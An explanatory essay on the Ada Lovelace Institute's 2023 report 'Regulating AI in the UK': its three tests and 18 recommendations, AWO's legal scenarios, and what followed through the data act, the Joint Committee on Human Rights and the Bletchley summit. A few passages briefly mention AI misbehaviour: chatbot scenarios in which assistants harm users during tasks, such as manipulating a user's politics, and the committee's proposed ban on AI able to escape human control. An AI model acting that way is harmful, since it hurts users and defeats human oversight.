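# The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Regulating AI in the UK" (2023): its criticisms, its recommendations and what became of them

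## The government's 2023 plan and the institute's three tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) assesses the British government's plan for governing artificial intelligence (AI), published four months earlier, in March 2023. Ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators and, at first, to pass no new law. The institute, an independent research body, accepted the outline of the plan but doubted that it would protect people without legislation, and made 18 recommendations for strengthening it.

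Britain had no single body of AI law at the time. Data protection, equality and human rights law applied across the whole economy, while separate regimes covered particular fields such as medical devices. Businesses had complained to the government that this patchwork was confusing, and the plan was partly a response to these complaints.

### How the scheme would work

The plan took the form of a white paper (a formal statement of policy that often precedes a law), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The department defined AI by two traits. One is adaptivity: a system infers patterns from data and may learn to do things its programmers did not foresee. The other is autonomy, meaning that some systems make decisions without a person's continuing control. Together they make it hard to explain an outcome or to settle who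 answers for it. The government therefore issued five principles:

- safety, security and robustness: systems work reliably, and those responsible keep identifying and managing the risks
- transparency and explainability: the people concerned can find out when and why a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk
- fairness: systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes
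- accountability and governance: there are clear lines of responsibility for supplying and using a system
- contestability and redress: people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Each regulator would apply the principles within its own field, according to what a system was used for. The government declined to assign risk levels to whole technologies or sectors, because a chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis.

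The department illustrated the process with a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. The guidance might cover what to tell applicants, how to check for bias and how a rejected candidate could contest the result. The firm would then follow it, perhaps with the help of a published technical standard. Existing law would still bind the firm, but the scheme did not oblige the regulators to write the guidance. Despite the fifth principle, the government also stated that its initial approach would not create any new rights or routes to redress.

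Some regulators had warned that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. The government replied that it expected to introduce, when parliamentary time allowed, a duty to have due regard to them, meaning a legal obligation to take them into account. The duty was deliberately light, since a regulator could consider a principle, decide that its sector needed no action, and still comply. The government would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

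That monitoring would fall to the "central functions", teams inside government that would support the regulators but not regulate AI themselves. They would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and identify gaps and conflicts between regulators' remits. They would also run a "sandbox", in which several regulators jointly advise firms on bringing new products to market. The department left open whether an independent body should eventually take over the work.

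Ministers had a reasonable case for waiting. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushed attempts to regulate AI could stifle innovation, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed. The cost of complying with complicated rules falls hardest on small firms, and the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. Legal definitions of AI go out of date quickly. Failing to use AI also means missing its benefits, for example in healthcare. Existing law still covered AI in the meantime, and the Equality Act 2010, for example, could already apply to a discriminatory algorithm.

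This argument for monitoring first and legislating later if the evidence calls for it holds only if somebody does the monitoring. Three years later, the institute warned in a new report, *Measuring Up*, that government still lacked ways to measure whether AI oversight was working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The warning concerned AI governance generally, not the central functions of 2023 specifically, but it is directly relevant to the argument for waiting.

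### The institute and its evidence

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and funds it. Its founding partners included the Royal Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Matt Davies wrote the 2023 report, with contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve.

"Regulating AI in the UK" drew on two expert roundtables, whose participants included the AI company DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress, several regulators and the government's Office for AI. Attendance did not imply endorsement. The law firm AWO analysed how far existing law would protect people in three imagined cases of harm. The institute also used desk research and a nationally representative survey, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, on public attitudes to 17 kinds of AI technology.

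In the survey, 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. Asked who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% chose the companies developing AI, compared with 17% of those over 55.

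These figures show that the public wants rules, but they do little to settle whether the government or its critics were right. The white paper relied on an independent regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and a respondent who wanted "laws and regulations" might have been content with proper enforcement of the existing ones. The legal analysis supported the institute's case more strongly.

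The institute had also made parts of this case before. In *Regulate to innovate*, Farmer and Parker (2021) urged the government to create a central function to oversee statutory rules for AI in every sector, with individual regulators writing codes of practice for their own. They also wanted more money for regulators and formal ways of sharing expertise. In 2023 the institute credited the government with adopting both the cross-sector statutory rules and the central functions. The white paper did include the central functions and an intention to pool expertise, but the credit was generous because the principles lacked statutory force, which was much of what Farmer and Parker had asked for.

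### Three tests and 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute took the five principles as given and asked what would determine whether they succeeded. Its answer was three tests. Coverage is whether the principles apply in practice across the entire economy, including places with no obvious regulator, such as recruitment or much of central government. Capability is whether regulators, and the other organisations that hold users of AI to account, have the powers and resources they need. Urgency is whether all this happens fast enough. The first version of the framework would not be in place until mid-2024, and by then, the institute expected, risky new models would already be part of everyday products. The recommendations fall under the tests as follows:

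- Coverage: (1) rethink the parts of a pending data protection bill that would weaken safeguards; (2) review existing rights and add new ones where needed; (3) publish a single statement of people's rights; (4) explore an AI ombudsman; (5) explain how the principles apply where no specific regulator exists.
- Capability: (6) place a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles; (7) explore common powers for regulators, including powers over developers; (8) clarify who is liable for harm; (9) fund regulators much better; (10) give civil society formal channels into regulation; (11) fund civil society groups to use them; (12) support standards and assurance.
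- Urgency: (13) set aside resources and parliamentary time for governing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products are built; (14) review how existing law applies to them; (15) pilot government monitoring of AI; (16) make developers report to government; (17) bring diverse voices and a broad idea of safety to the coming AI summit; (18) consider public investment in AI.

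Many of the recommendations use weak verbs, so the government could "explore" an ombudsman or "consider" investment, take no further action, and still have followed them. The summary table mistakenly assigns the duty in recommendation 6 to "legislators", while the full text assigns it to regulators. Some cross-references between recommendations are off by one.

The institute praised the prospect of a "context-based, institutionally focused model" that other countries might follow, but wanted it backed by statute. It did not ask Britain to copy the European Union's AI Act, still a draft in 2023, which sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some outright and sets strict requirements for those it classes as high-risk. In October 2023, Birtwistle told the House of Lords that regulating AI close to the point of use has many advantages because AI's effects depend so much on context. His evidence appears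 in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said the approach works only with well-resourced regulators, full coverage and good coordination, and that the institute's research suggested Britain did not have them.

The institute departed from the white paper's logic on one point. The government wanted to regulate uses of AI and thought it was too early for specific action on foundation models. The institute wanted regulators to have powers over the developers of these models as well, because a fault in one model can spread to every product that depends on it.

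### Civil society, assurance and public money

Four of the recommendations concern people and institutions outside the regulators. In Recommendation 10, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for formal, funded channels through which consumer groups, trade unions and groups representing vulnerable people could take part in the work of regulators and the central functions. It reasoned that these organisations are often well placed to see harm as it happens. The government had promised in its white paper to consult them, but responding takes staff time that a small charity may not have. The institute pointed to Open Banking, a scheme for sharing bank data, which was praised for putting civil society appointees on its expert groups but criticised for not funding their participation.

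Recommendation 11 extended the idea to union branches and local community organisations. Ring-fenced money and shared expertise would help them challenge organisations that use AI, guide people through complaints, and report harms to regulators. The institute put no figure on the funds and did not suggest who should choose the recipients. The second omission matters because the institute warned that some civil society groups get most of their money from large companies and may not be independent. A badly designed fund could therefore increase the influence of large companies, which it was meant to balance.

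Recommendation 12 was closer to the government's thinking. Technical standards are agreed specifications for doing something well. Assurance means checking and communicating whether a system can be trusted, through audits, impact assessments or performance tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to apply standards in layers: first general ones on matters such as risk management, then ones for particular problems such as bias, then ones for specific sectors. It also gave standards and assurance an important role with foundation models, for which it planned no specific rules.

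The institute supported all this but warned that the assurance market was young and could become a point of failure if policymakers expected too much of it. Because companies can decline voluntary audits, the institute suggested some compulsion, such as mandatory impact assessments in particular sectors or requirements in public procurement, along with sector-specific guidance on risks and training for assessors. It also wanted support for outside investigators. Civil society groups, academics and companies had carried out many of the best-known assessments without the developer's permission, and often with little access to the system. These proposals are sensible, though the institute's label "non-regulatory" doesn't quite fit mandatory assessment.

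Recommendation 18, on public investment, is a slightly odd fit for the urgency test. It belongs there because a few large companies were steering AI towards commercial products such as chatbots, and the longer this went on, the harder it would be to change course. The institute compared its idea to the American Inflation Reduction Act, which uses public money to draw private investment towards climate goals. It doubted that the benefits of a state-built rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, would justify the cost, so it suggested smaller projects, such as recommendation algorithms for public services and data analysis tools for local councils. The government had already earmarked £900 million for computing power, so the disagreement was less about the amount than about who should decide what to spend it on.

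### Reception

The report came out on 18 July 2023, the day the foreign secretary chaired the UN Security Council's first session on AI. The timing suited the institute's argument. Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that international coordination was welcome but not sufficient, and that the government had to strengthen its domestic proposals if it wanted others to take it seriously. UKTN (2023) reported that he also commended the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for his global leadership on AI.

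Much of the criticism was already familiar. Sanchez-Graells, in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, had noted critical first reactions to the white paper from the institute, the Public Law Project and the Royal Statistical Society. The institute's July report added a detailed list of remedies and drew some support from both main parties. In PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy*, Labour's Alex Davies-Jones called for urgent regulation and accused ministers of "talking a good game". Robert Buckland, a Conservative former justice secretary, welcomed the findings and raised a concern about judicial review. A court can trace how a minister reached a decision, but it may be unable to do the same for a decision made by an inscrutable machine. Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records that in March 2024 the sponsor of a Lords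 bill for an AI authority cited the report on the gaps in regulation.

Industry was less divided than one might expect. The head of Trustible, which sells AI governance software, told Crouse (2023), in *Independent Ada Lovelace Institute Asks UK Government to Firm up AI Regulation*, that his firm agreed with many of the recommendations. Such a company gains from more rules, so this is weak evidence of wider business opinion. The trade body techUK, which has around 1,000 members, is a better guide. Its witness told the Communications and Digital Committee in October that it broadly supported the white paper as proportionate and focused on outcomes. But she also wanted more money for regulators and a central function independent enough to report almost directly to Parliament, which put techUK close to the institute, at least on capability.

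A government spokesperson defended the approach to PoliticsHome as proportionate and adaptable, and said ministers would intervene further where they saw risks that needed it. To some extent they did, and the following February the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited them with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI.

Viscount Camrose, a minister in the responsible department, gave the fullest defence of the government's plan six days after the report was published. His speech to the Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th July 2023* (2023), did not mention the report. He called the white paper a first step, said that work on the central functions was speeding up, and pointed to more than 400 written responses and to meetings with civil society groups and unions. He was more definite about AI at work, saying that where it might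 challenge someone's rights, Britain already had "a strong system of legislation and enforcement". AWO's lawyers had just examined an AI system that manages workers' shifts and concluded that enforcement was unlikely to prevent the harm.

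## Would existing law protect a person harmed by AI?

AWO's lawyers concluded that often it would not, though much depended on where the harm happened. They worked through three imagined cases. An employer uses an AI system to manage workers' shifts. A lender analyses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice) as part of a mortgage application. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, advises applicants through a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO asked the same five questions about each case, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published the ratings:

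| Question | Shift management | Biometric mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements to consider in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person find out about the harm and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
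| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The shift worker has the least practical help. The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, and the Equality Act place some requirements on the employer, but they do not cover every harm in the scenario and would not stop the employer from using the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce these laws, but both are short of information, powers and money. A worker might notice a problem from a pay statement, but would then have to bring a civil claim over the misuse of data or go to an employment tribunal. A tribunal claim depends on employment status or on a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as race, and neither route helps if the system only makes the job worse.

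The mortgage applicant is the best protected, because of two institutions. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees a single sector and has strong enforcement powers, and its rules may bar the lender from using the tool in this way at all. If the harm happens anyway, the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints free of charge. But an ombudsman can help only people who complain, and AWO thought this harm especially hard for an applicant to detect because the algorithm's logic is hidden. An applicant may assume they were rejected because of their income and not think to ask whether their face played a part.

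In the benefits case, redress is practical although prevention is "very unlikely", because the two depend on different bodies. A claimant can appeal against a benefit decision, use the DWP's own scheme for compensating maladministration, and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. These routes cover official mistakes in general, so it matters little whether the bad advice came from a chatbot or a clerk. Prevention requires somebody to examine the chatbot beforehand. Only the ICO could do so, and it takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. Government guidance on AI in the public sector is not binding, and nobody monitors whether departments follow it. Redress is also incomplete. The DWP scheme may not cover knock-on losses, and a person who doesn't apply because of the chatbot's wrong advice has no decision to appeal against.

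The mortgage and benefits cases also provide the best argument for relying on existing law. The Financial Ombudsman Service and benefit appeals were not designed for AI, yet both would work tolerably well for people who know that something has gone wrong. But much of the economy has nothing similar. The institute listed recruitment, parts of education and policing, tax fraud detection and retail among the areas with patchy regulation or none.

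Three cases can show that gaps exist but not how common they are, and the institute chose the cases. It also told AWO to assume that the government would carry out its proposals and that Parliament would pass the pending Data Protection and Digital Information Bill unchanged. The ratings therefore describe the law as it was predicted to become, with weaker data protection than Britain had in July 2023.

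The institute and AWO have since repeated the exercise with AI assistants. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes four scenarios: a wellbeing app that misses signs of worsening mental health, an assistant that spends and invests a user's money badly, a legal assistant that gives benefit claimants wrong advice, and a companion that gradually makes its user's politics more intolerant. Legal coverage was poor in all four, even the financial one, although finance had been the best-covered area in 2023. This is partly because protections often apply only once a threshold is met. An app marketed as "emotional support" will probably fall outside the rules on medical devices, because its maker claims no medical purpose. Users also struggle to prove what happened, since data protection law entitles them to general information about how their data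 is used but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. Smakman works for the institute and AWO again did the legal analysis, so the study adds more cases but not an independent opinion.

### From the gaps to the recommendations

Data protection law was relevant in every scenario, and in the benefits case the ICO was the only regulator that might have prevented the harm. In Recommendation 1, the institute therefore asked the government to rethink the data bill. The bill would have limited most accountability requirements to high-risk uses of data, made automated decisions easier, and curbed the ICO's freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers. For harms that existing statutes don't cover, such as worse working conditions, the institute used Recommendation 2 to ask for a review of the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and for new rights where the review found them necessary.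 It already regarded biometrics as one such area.

Recommendation 3, a single public statement of people's rights, is cheaper but does less. Its model was the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which has no legal force. Such a statement would help a mortgage applicant who did not know about the ombudsman, but not a worker who has no right to enforce.

The AI ombudsman in Recommendation 4 would give people somewhere to complain in fields without a complaints body, as they have in the mortgage case. It would resolve complaints or send people to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. The institute suggested a pilot, and pointed out that businesses were getting a sandbox and a joint advice service from several regulators while harmed individuals were getting no equivalent. The design is slightly confused, however, because the institute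 wanted the ombudsman to act as an advocate for the individual, whereas the Financial Ombudsman Service adjudicates impartially between customer and firm.

Recommendation 5 dealt with areas where no regulator is clearly responsible for applying the five principles. The government could widen existing regulators' remits or create a "backstop regulator" connected to the ombudsman.

In Recommendation 6, the institute supported the light duty that the government had proposed for regulators, but wanted it backed by reports to Parliament against set performance measures, published data, and a formal process for notifying ministers of risks that existing rules don't control. Recommendation 7 proposed common powers for regulators. Education regulators cannot compel organisations to publish particular data, and many regulators can act only once a product is in use, when the fault may lie in a model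 that another company built. The institute wanted regulators to be able to impose safety requirements on developers before a product is in use.

The same supply chain is the reason for Recommendation 8, on liability. Powerful developers can use contracts to pass legal and financial risk to the smaller businesses that buy their systems. The institute argued that this is particularly bad for Britain, whose AI industry is stronger in applying models than in building them. Clearer law could put the risk on whoever is best able to reduce it.

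In Recommendation 9, on funding, the institute put annual regulatory funding for civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail at tens of millions of pounds or more, and expected AI to need a similar amount. This is a rough benchmark, because the institute gave no figures for individual regulators and did not separately estimate the cost of regulating AI.

A weakness of the nine recommendations is that none is chiefly about helping people discover and prove harm, although all three cases scored badly on this. The institute did propose a right to meaningful information about individual decisions, including partly automated ones, but in a box attached to Recommendation 7. In Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the AWO solicitor Alex Lawrence-Archer said that people need regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic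 ways to enforce those rights. People also need to know when they have grounds to use them.

### What became of the data bill

The bill lapsed when Parliament ended before the July 2024 general election. The new Labour government included parts of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

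The institute did not get its way on automated decisions. With a few exceptions, Article 22 of the UK GDPR had prohibited organisations from leaving a decision entirely to software if it had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Act replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

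The restriction on decisions made by software alone still applies to significant decisions based even partly on "special category" data, meaning sensitive information such as health or ethnicity, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. For other data, an organisation may let software decide alone if it provides safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists them: the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

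In AWO's cases, the new rules would probably let the employer automate shifts using ordinary work records if it offered the safeguards. The mortgage case is harder because biometric data counts as special category data when an organisation uses it to identify someone. A lender that analysed a voice to judge creditworthiness might therefore argue that the stricter rule did not apply. The DWP chatbot gives advice but does not make decisions, so neither the old article nor the new ones would help a claimant much.

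There are reasonable arguments for the change. Osborne Clarke expects it to give organisations more flexibility and make the law clearer, and people keep the right to bring in a human. The duty to tell people about a decision also addresses the problem of discovery, at least on paper. But AWO had already taken such safeguards into account in its low ratings, because the 2023 bill contained them too. The gain in clarity is also debatable. The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026, and Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft "relatively dense", partly because it has to cover both the relaxed and the stricter rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* treats the new rules, together with looser limits on reusing personal data to train AI, as Britain's most significant departure from EU data protection law since Brexit.

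Recommendation 1 was partly met, though. The 2025 Act left out the earlier bill's cuts to record-keeping and impact assessments, which were a large part of the institute's objections. It also strengthened the ICO's enforcement powers and created a statutory complaints regime, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to run a procedure for data protection complaints. This gives people a first step even in unregulated fields such as recruitment, although the organisation they are complaining about is the first to judge the complaint.

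### Ten million pounds and no duty

The Conservative government had answered the institute's other demands in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on the white paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave regulators £10 million to "jumpstart" their AI capabilities. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI. An equal split among 13 would have given each a one-off sum of about £770,000, while the institute's benchmark was tens of millions every year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the regulators could also spend some of their existing budgets on AI. Still, the same announcement included £80 million for AI research hubs, eight times as much as the regulators received.

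The department did not introduce the statutory duty. It asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, began building the promised central functions, and planned a steering committee to coordinate the work. It repeated its argument for waiting, but accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. The government and the institute therefore disagreed more about when to introduce such measures than about whether they were needed, but the timing mattered a good deal to people already subject to automated decisions.

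The department also launched the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot in which four regulators advised businesses on new products. People harmed by AI still had no equivalent service. A Commons committee that examined the policy in 2024 wanted much stronger coordination, including joint investigations and an easier way to pass cases between regulators. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, this would amount to an AI regulator in all but name.

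Britain still has neither an AI ombudsman nor a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles. In February 2026 regulators told a parliamentary inquiry that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and warned that new powers alone would not be enough. Their evidence supports Recommendation 9, but it also suggests that a government sceptical of new law could achieve something just by funding the enforcement of existing law.

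### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

That inquiry produced the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee's members come from both Houses of Parliament and several parties. They received more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions, and concluded that the law was "patchy and confused". People often do not know that an organisation is using AI in ways that affect them, and gaps between regulators leave some of the people it harms without redress. One of the committee's examples, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, resembles AWO's shift-management case.

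The committee was particularly critical of how freely large developers can pass liability down the supply chain to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems. Deployers often have less power and money, and are not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, which is essentially the institute's argument for Recommendation 8. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings, adds that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. The institute had asked for such powers three years earlier, in Recommendation 7.

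This agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and from AWO's legal director, Ravi Naik. But the committee also heard from technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI, and its members included Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench politicians.

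The committee's proposals go well beyond what the institute proposed in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The committee wants an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and requires prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. Developers and deployers would both have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. The bans would cover subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions and some uses of biometric data. They would also cover the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control.

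The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions than the 2025 Act provides. It insists that having a "human in the loop" does not in itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The safeguards cover decisions taken without such involvement, so an employer could easily avoid them if a manager's routine click on "approve" counted.

A single independent regulator would oversee the system, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, punish wrongdoing and take concerns from the public. It would do much of the work that the institute had divided between an ombudsman, a backstop regulator and existing regulators with new powers.

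AWO's cases give some reason for caution about a new AI regulator, which would have a wide remit. People were best protected where a regulator knew one sector well, and least protected where regulators had to cover the whole economy. AWO blamed the weakness of these broader regulators on insufficient powers, resources and information, and on their reluctance to use the powers they had. Parliament could avoid most of these problems in a new body, but only with a budget far larger than the one-off £10 million of 2024. The obligation to disclose when and how AI is in use may be the more valuable proposal, because it addresses a weakness found in all of AWO's cases.

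The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. On 17 November, campaigners wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that no reply had come. The complaint remained when the letter was published on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The signatories feared that the silence reflected a habit of overlooking human rights. A late reply is weak evidence for that, especially after a change of prime minister and a reorganisation of the responsible department in July. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also raised the problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which includes liability and redress among ten gaps in the rules for AI.

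## Foundation models and the Bletchley Park summit

The benefits chatbot in AWO's third case ran on a foundation model. If its bad advice came from a fault in that model, a claimant could appeal or complain about the Department for Work and Pensions, but neither process would cover the company that built the model. The same fault might also appear in a bank's chatbot or a school's homework tool, where different regulators, or none, would be responsible for it. By July 2023, foundation models were part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, its Office software and the language app Duolingo.

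### Why regulation by sector struggles

Foundation models are too far up the supply chain for many regulators to reach easily. One company trains the model, sometimes with other companies' data and computing power. A cloud provider may host it, and another business builds an application on it. When the application causes harm, a regulator may be unable to tell which of these companies should put it right.

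A model with many uses also fits badly into a system that regulates AI by use. Its abilities, including harmful ones, may grow as the developer adds data and computing power. Some companies keep a model on their own servers and control access to it, while others let anyone download it, which makes it harder to control the model and establish liability.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was also worried about the size of the developers. Training takes huge amounts of money and data, which Google, Microsoft and Meta already had. Only 21% of people with AI doctorates went into industry in 2004, but almost 70% did in 2020. A small regulator would struggle to challenge such companies. But a handful of rich developers are also much easier to find and inspect than the thousands of businesses that use their models.

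### Recommendations 13 to 17

In Recommendation 13, the institute asked the government to immediately set aside money and parliamentary time for a law on foundation models. It thought new powers for regulators, clearer liability and compulsory transparency would probably all need legislation.

The review in Recommendation 14 could begin without a new law. It would examine how far regulators could enforce data protection, equality and intellectual property law against foundation models, and what was stopping them. The institute considered many models' compliance "questionable", but compliance was hard to check while developers kept their training data secret. The review would therefore help show what developers should have to disclose.

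Recommendation 15 concerned the government's own knowledge. Officials relied largely on industry for information about AI, and the institute feared that the resulting rules would suit established companies. It wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government research team with £100 million, to start small pilot projects straight away:

- a national repository of harms and failures, which would build on the existing AI Incident Database and add reports from regulators
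- tests of foundation models, for example for toxic output, invented facts and bomb-making instructions, and separate tests of products built on them, such as medical diagnosis tools
- regular monitoring of computing power, using financial reports, customs and export records, and information that companies volunteered

Computing power is easier to track than data or talent, so a sharp rise in its use could give early warning of more capable models. The repository had expert support. In a survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% agreed that AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

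Recommendation 16 would require developers to report to the government. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to their models. The institute wanted to build on this first with contracts, which could be arranged quickly, and then with a legal duty to report. Developers would notify the government when they began a large training run, so that regulators could prepare for a new model before its launch. They would also provide access to training data, the results of internal audits, and information about their supply chains. Training data can help regulators explain bias or find misuse of personal information, and supply chain information can help them identify who can fix a fault.

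These duties would cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain, not only "frontier" ones. According to Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, the summit's use of that term drew on a July 2023 paper by researchers at AI developers and policy organisations, which defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) objected in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* that there was no agreed way to identify such a model, and that some people in industry claimed none was yet in use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, warned that if the frontier moves whenever a better model appears, rules may stop applying to older models that are just as dangerous as before. The institute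 did not propose a definition of "powerful", although that term needs one too.

Recommendation 17 was about the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak was to host that autumn. The institute wanted independent researchers and people affected by AI to take part. It also wanted a broad definition of safety and concrete commitments from governments and companies.

### What the summit delivered

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that AI already posed significant risks in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and that bias, privacy and human rights needed attention. However, their agenda for joint work covered only frontier AI, which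 they said had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in response, but each country remained free to choose its own rules.

On the second day, a smaller group met, made up of ten countries, the European Union and leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among them. The group agreed on the importance of testing frontier models before and after release for risks to national security, safety and society, but the companies took on no legal duty. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to carry out such tests, and its first milestone was to be ready for the models due in 2024.

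The results matched the institute's recommendations only in part:

| Recommendation | Outcome of the summit |
|---|---|
| 13. Time for a law | No bill, and no promise of one |
| 14. Review of existing law | No review among the agreed outcomes |
| 15. Pilot projects | A permanent testing body, but no incident repository or monitoring of computing power |
| 16. Reporting by contract, then by law | Voluntary access to models and voluntary safety policies |
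| 17. Diverse voices and a broad definition of safety | A few civil society groups present, and a joint agenda limited to frontier AI |

The government did more on testing than the institute had asked. The institute had suggested small pilots, but AISI became a lasting organisation with a much larger budget. The companies' safety policies were also useful because they gave outsiders something to compare and criticise. The companies released them on 27 October at the technology secretary's request, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

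The largest gap was over whether to make companies' commitments legally binding. Two months earlier, Davies and Birtwistle had asked for a clear path from voluntary promises to legal requirements with strong penalties. During the summit, as the government repeated that it would not "rush to regulate", Birtwistle told the Science Media Centre that more than a decade of research on AI's effects already justified regulation. He wanted companies to make detailed commitments on all AI harms in the meantime, and governments to publish plans for replacing these "sticking plasters" with law.

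Allen & Overy's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* reports that trade unions and non-profit organisations also criticised the summit's guest list, in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The Ada Lovelace Institute was invited, and it joined other civil society participants in signing CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The signatories complained that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI. They asked governments to start by enforcing existing laws, and argued that companies should not assess their own work. A summit with about 100 participants could not represent everyone affected by AI, but the second day is harder to defend, because only governments and companies took part in the session that settled the plans for testing.

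### What should "AI safety" cover?

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted the harms of AI into four kinds. Accidental harms come from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly, such as a self-driving car that crashes or recruitment software that discriminates. Misuse includes the deliberate spread of false information. Structural harms are changes to whole social, political or economic systems, such as widespread job losses. Upstream harms arise while companies develop AI, through poor working conditions, environmental damage or the improper use of personal data and copyrighted work.

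The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* defined AI safety just as broadly, as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The disagreement was over which harms should come first. The institute tried to defuse it by arguing that addressing present harms and extreme risks, including AI's claimed threat to humanity's existence, required the same institutional capabilities, above all regulators' ability to examine developers.

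This is largely true of gathering information. With access to a model, one team can test it for racial bias while another checks whether it would help someone build a weapon. Both can use reports from developers and records of past incidents, since a minor failure may be an early sign of a serious one. The communiqué is also some evidence of common ground. Its signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. They called for independent testing at every stage of development.

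The claim is weaker for remedies. An ombudsman may recover a claimant's lost benefits but cannot undo a pandemic. Wheeler said that harms on the scale discussed at the summit could not be addressed after they had occurred. The most direct safeguard against them might be a power to halt a training run, which is not among the 18 recommendations and would not help a worker whose employer already uses unfair scheduling software. The two agendas also need different expertise, since judging whether a model could help design a pathogen takes biologists and considerable secrecy, while judging scheduling software takes employment lawyers and workplace evidence. Even where the agendas need the same powers, they compete for staff and money.

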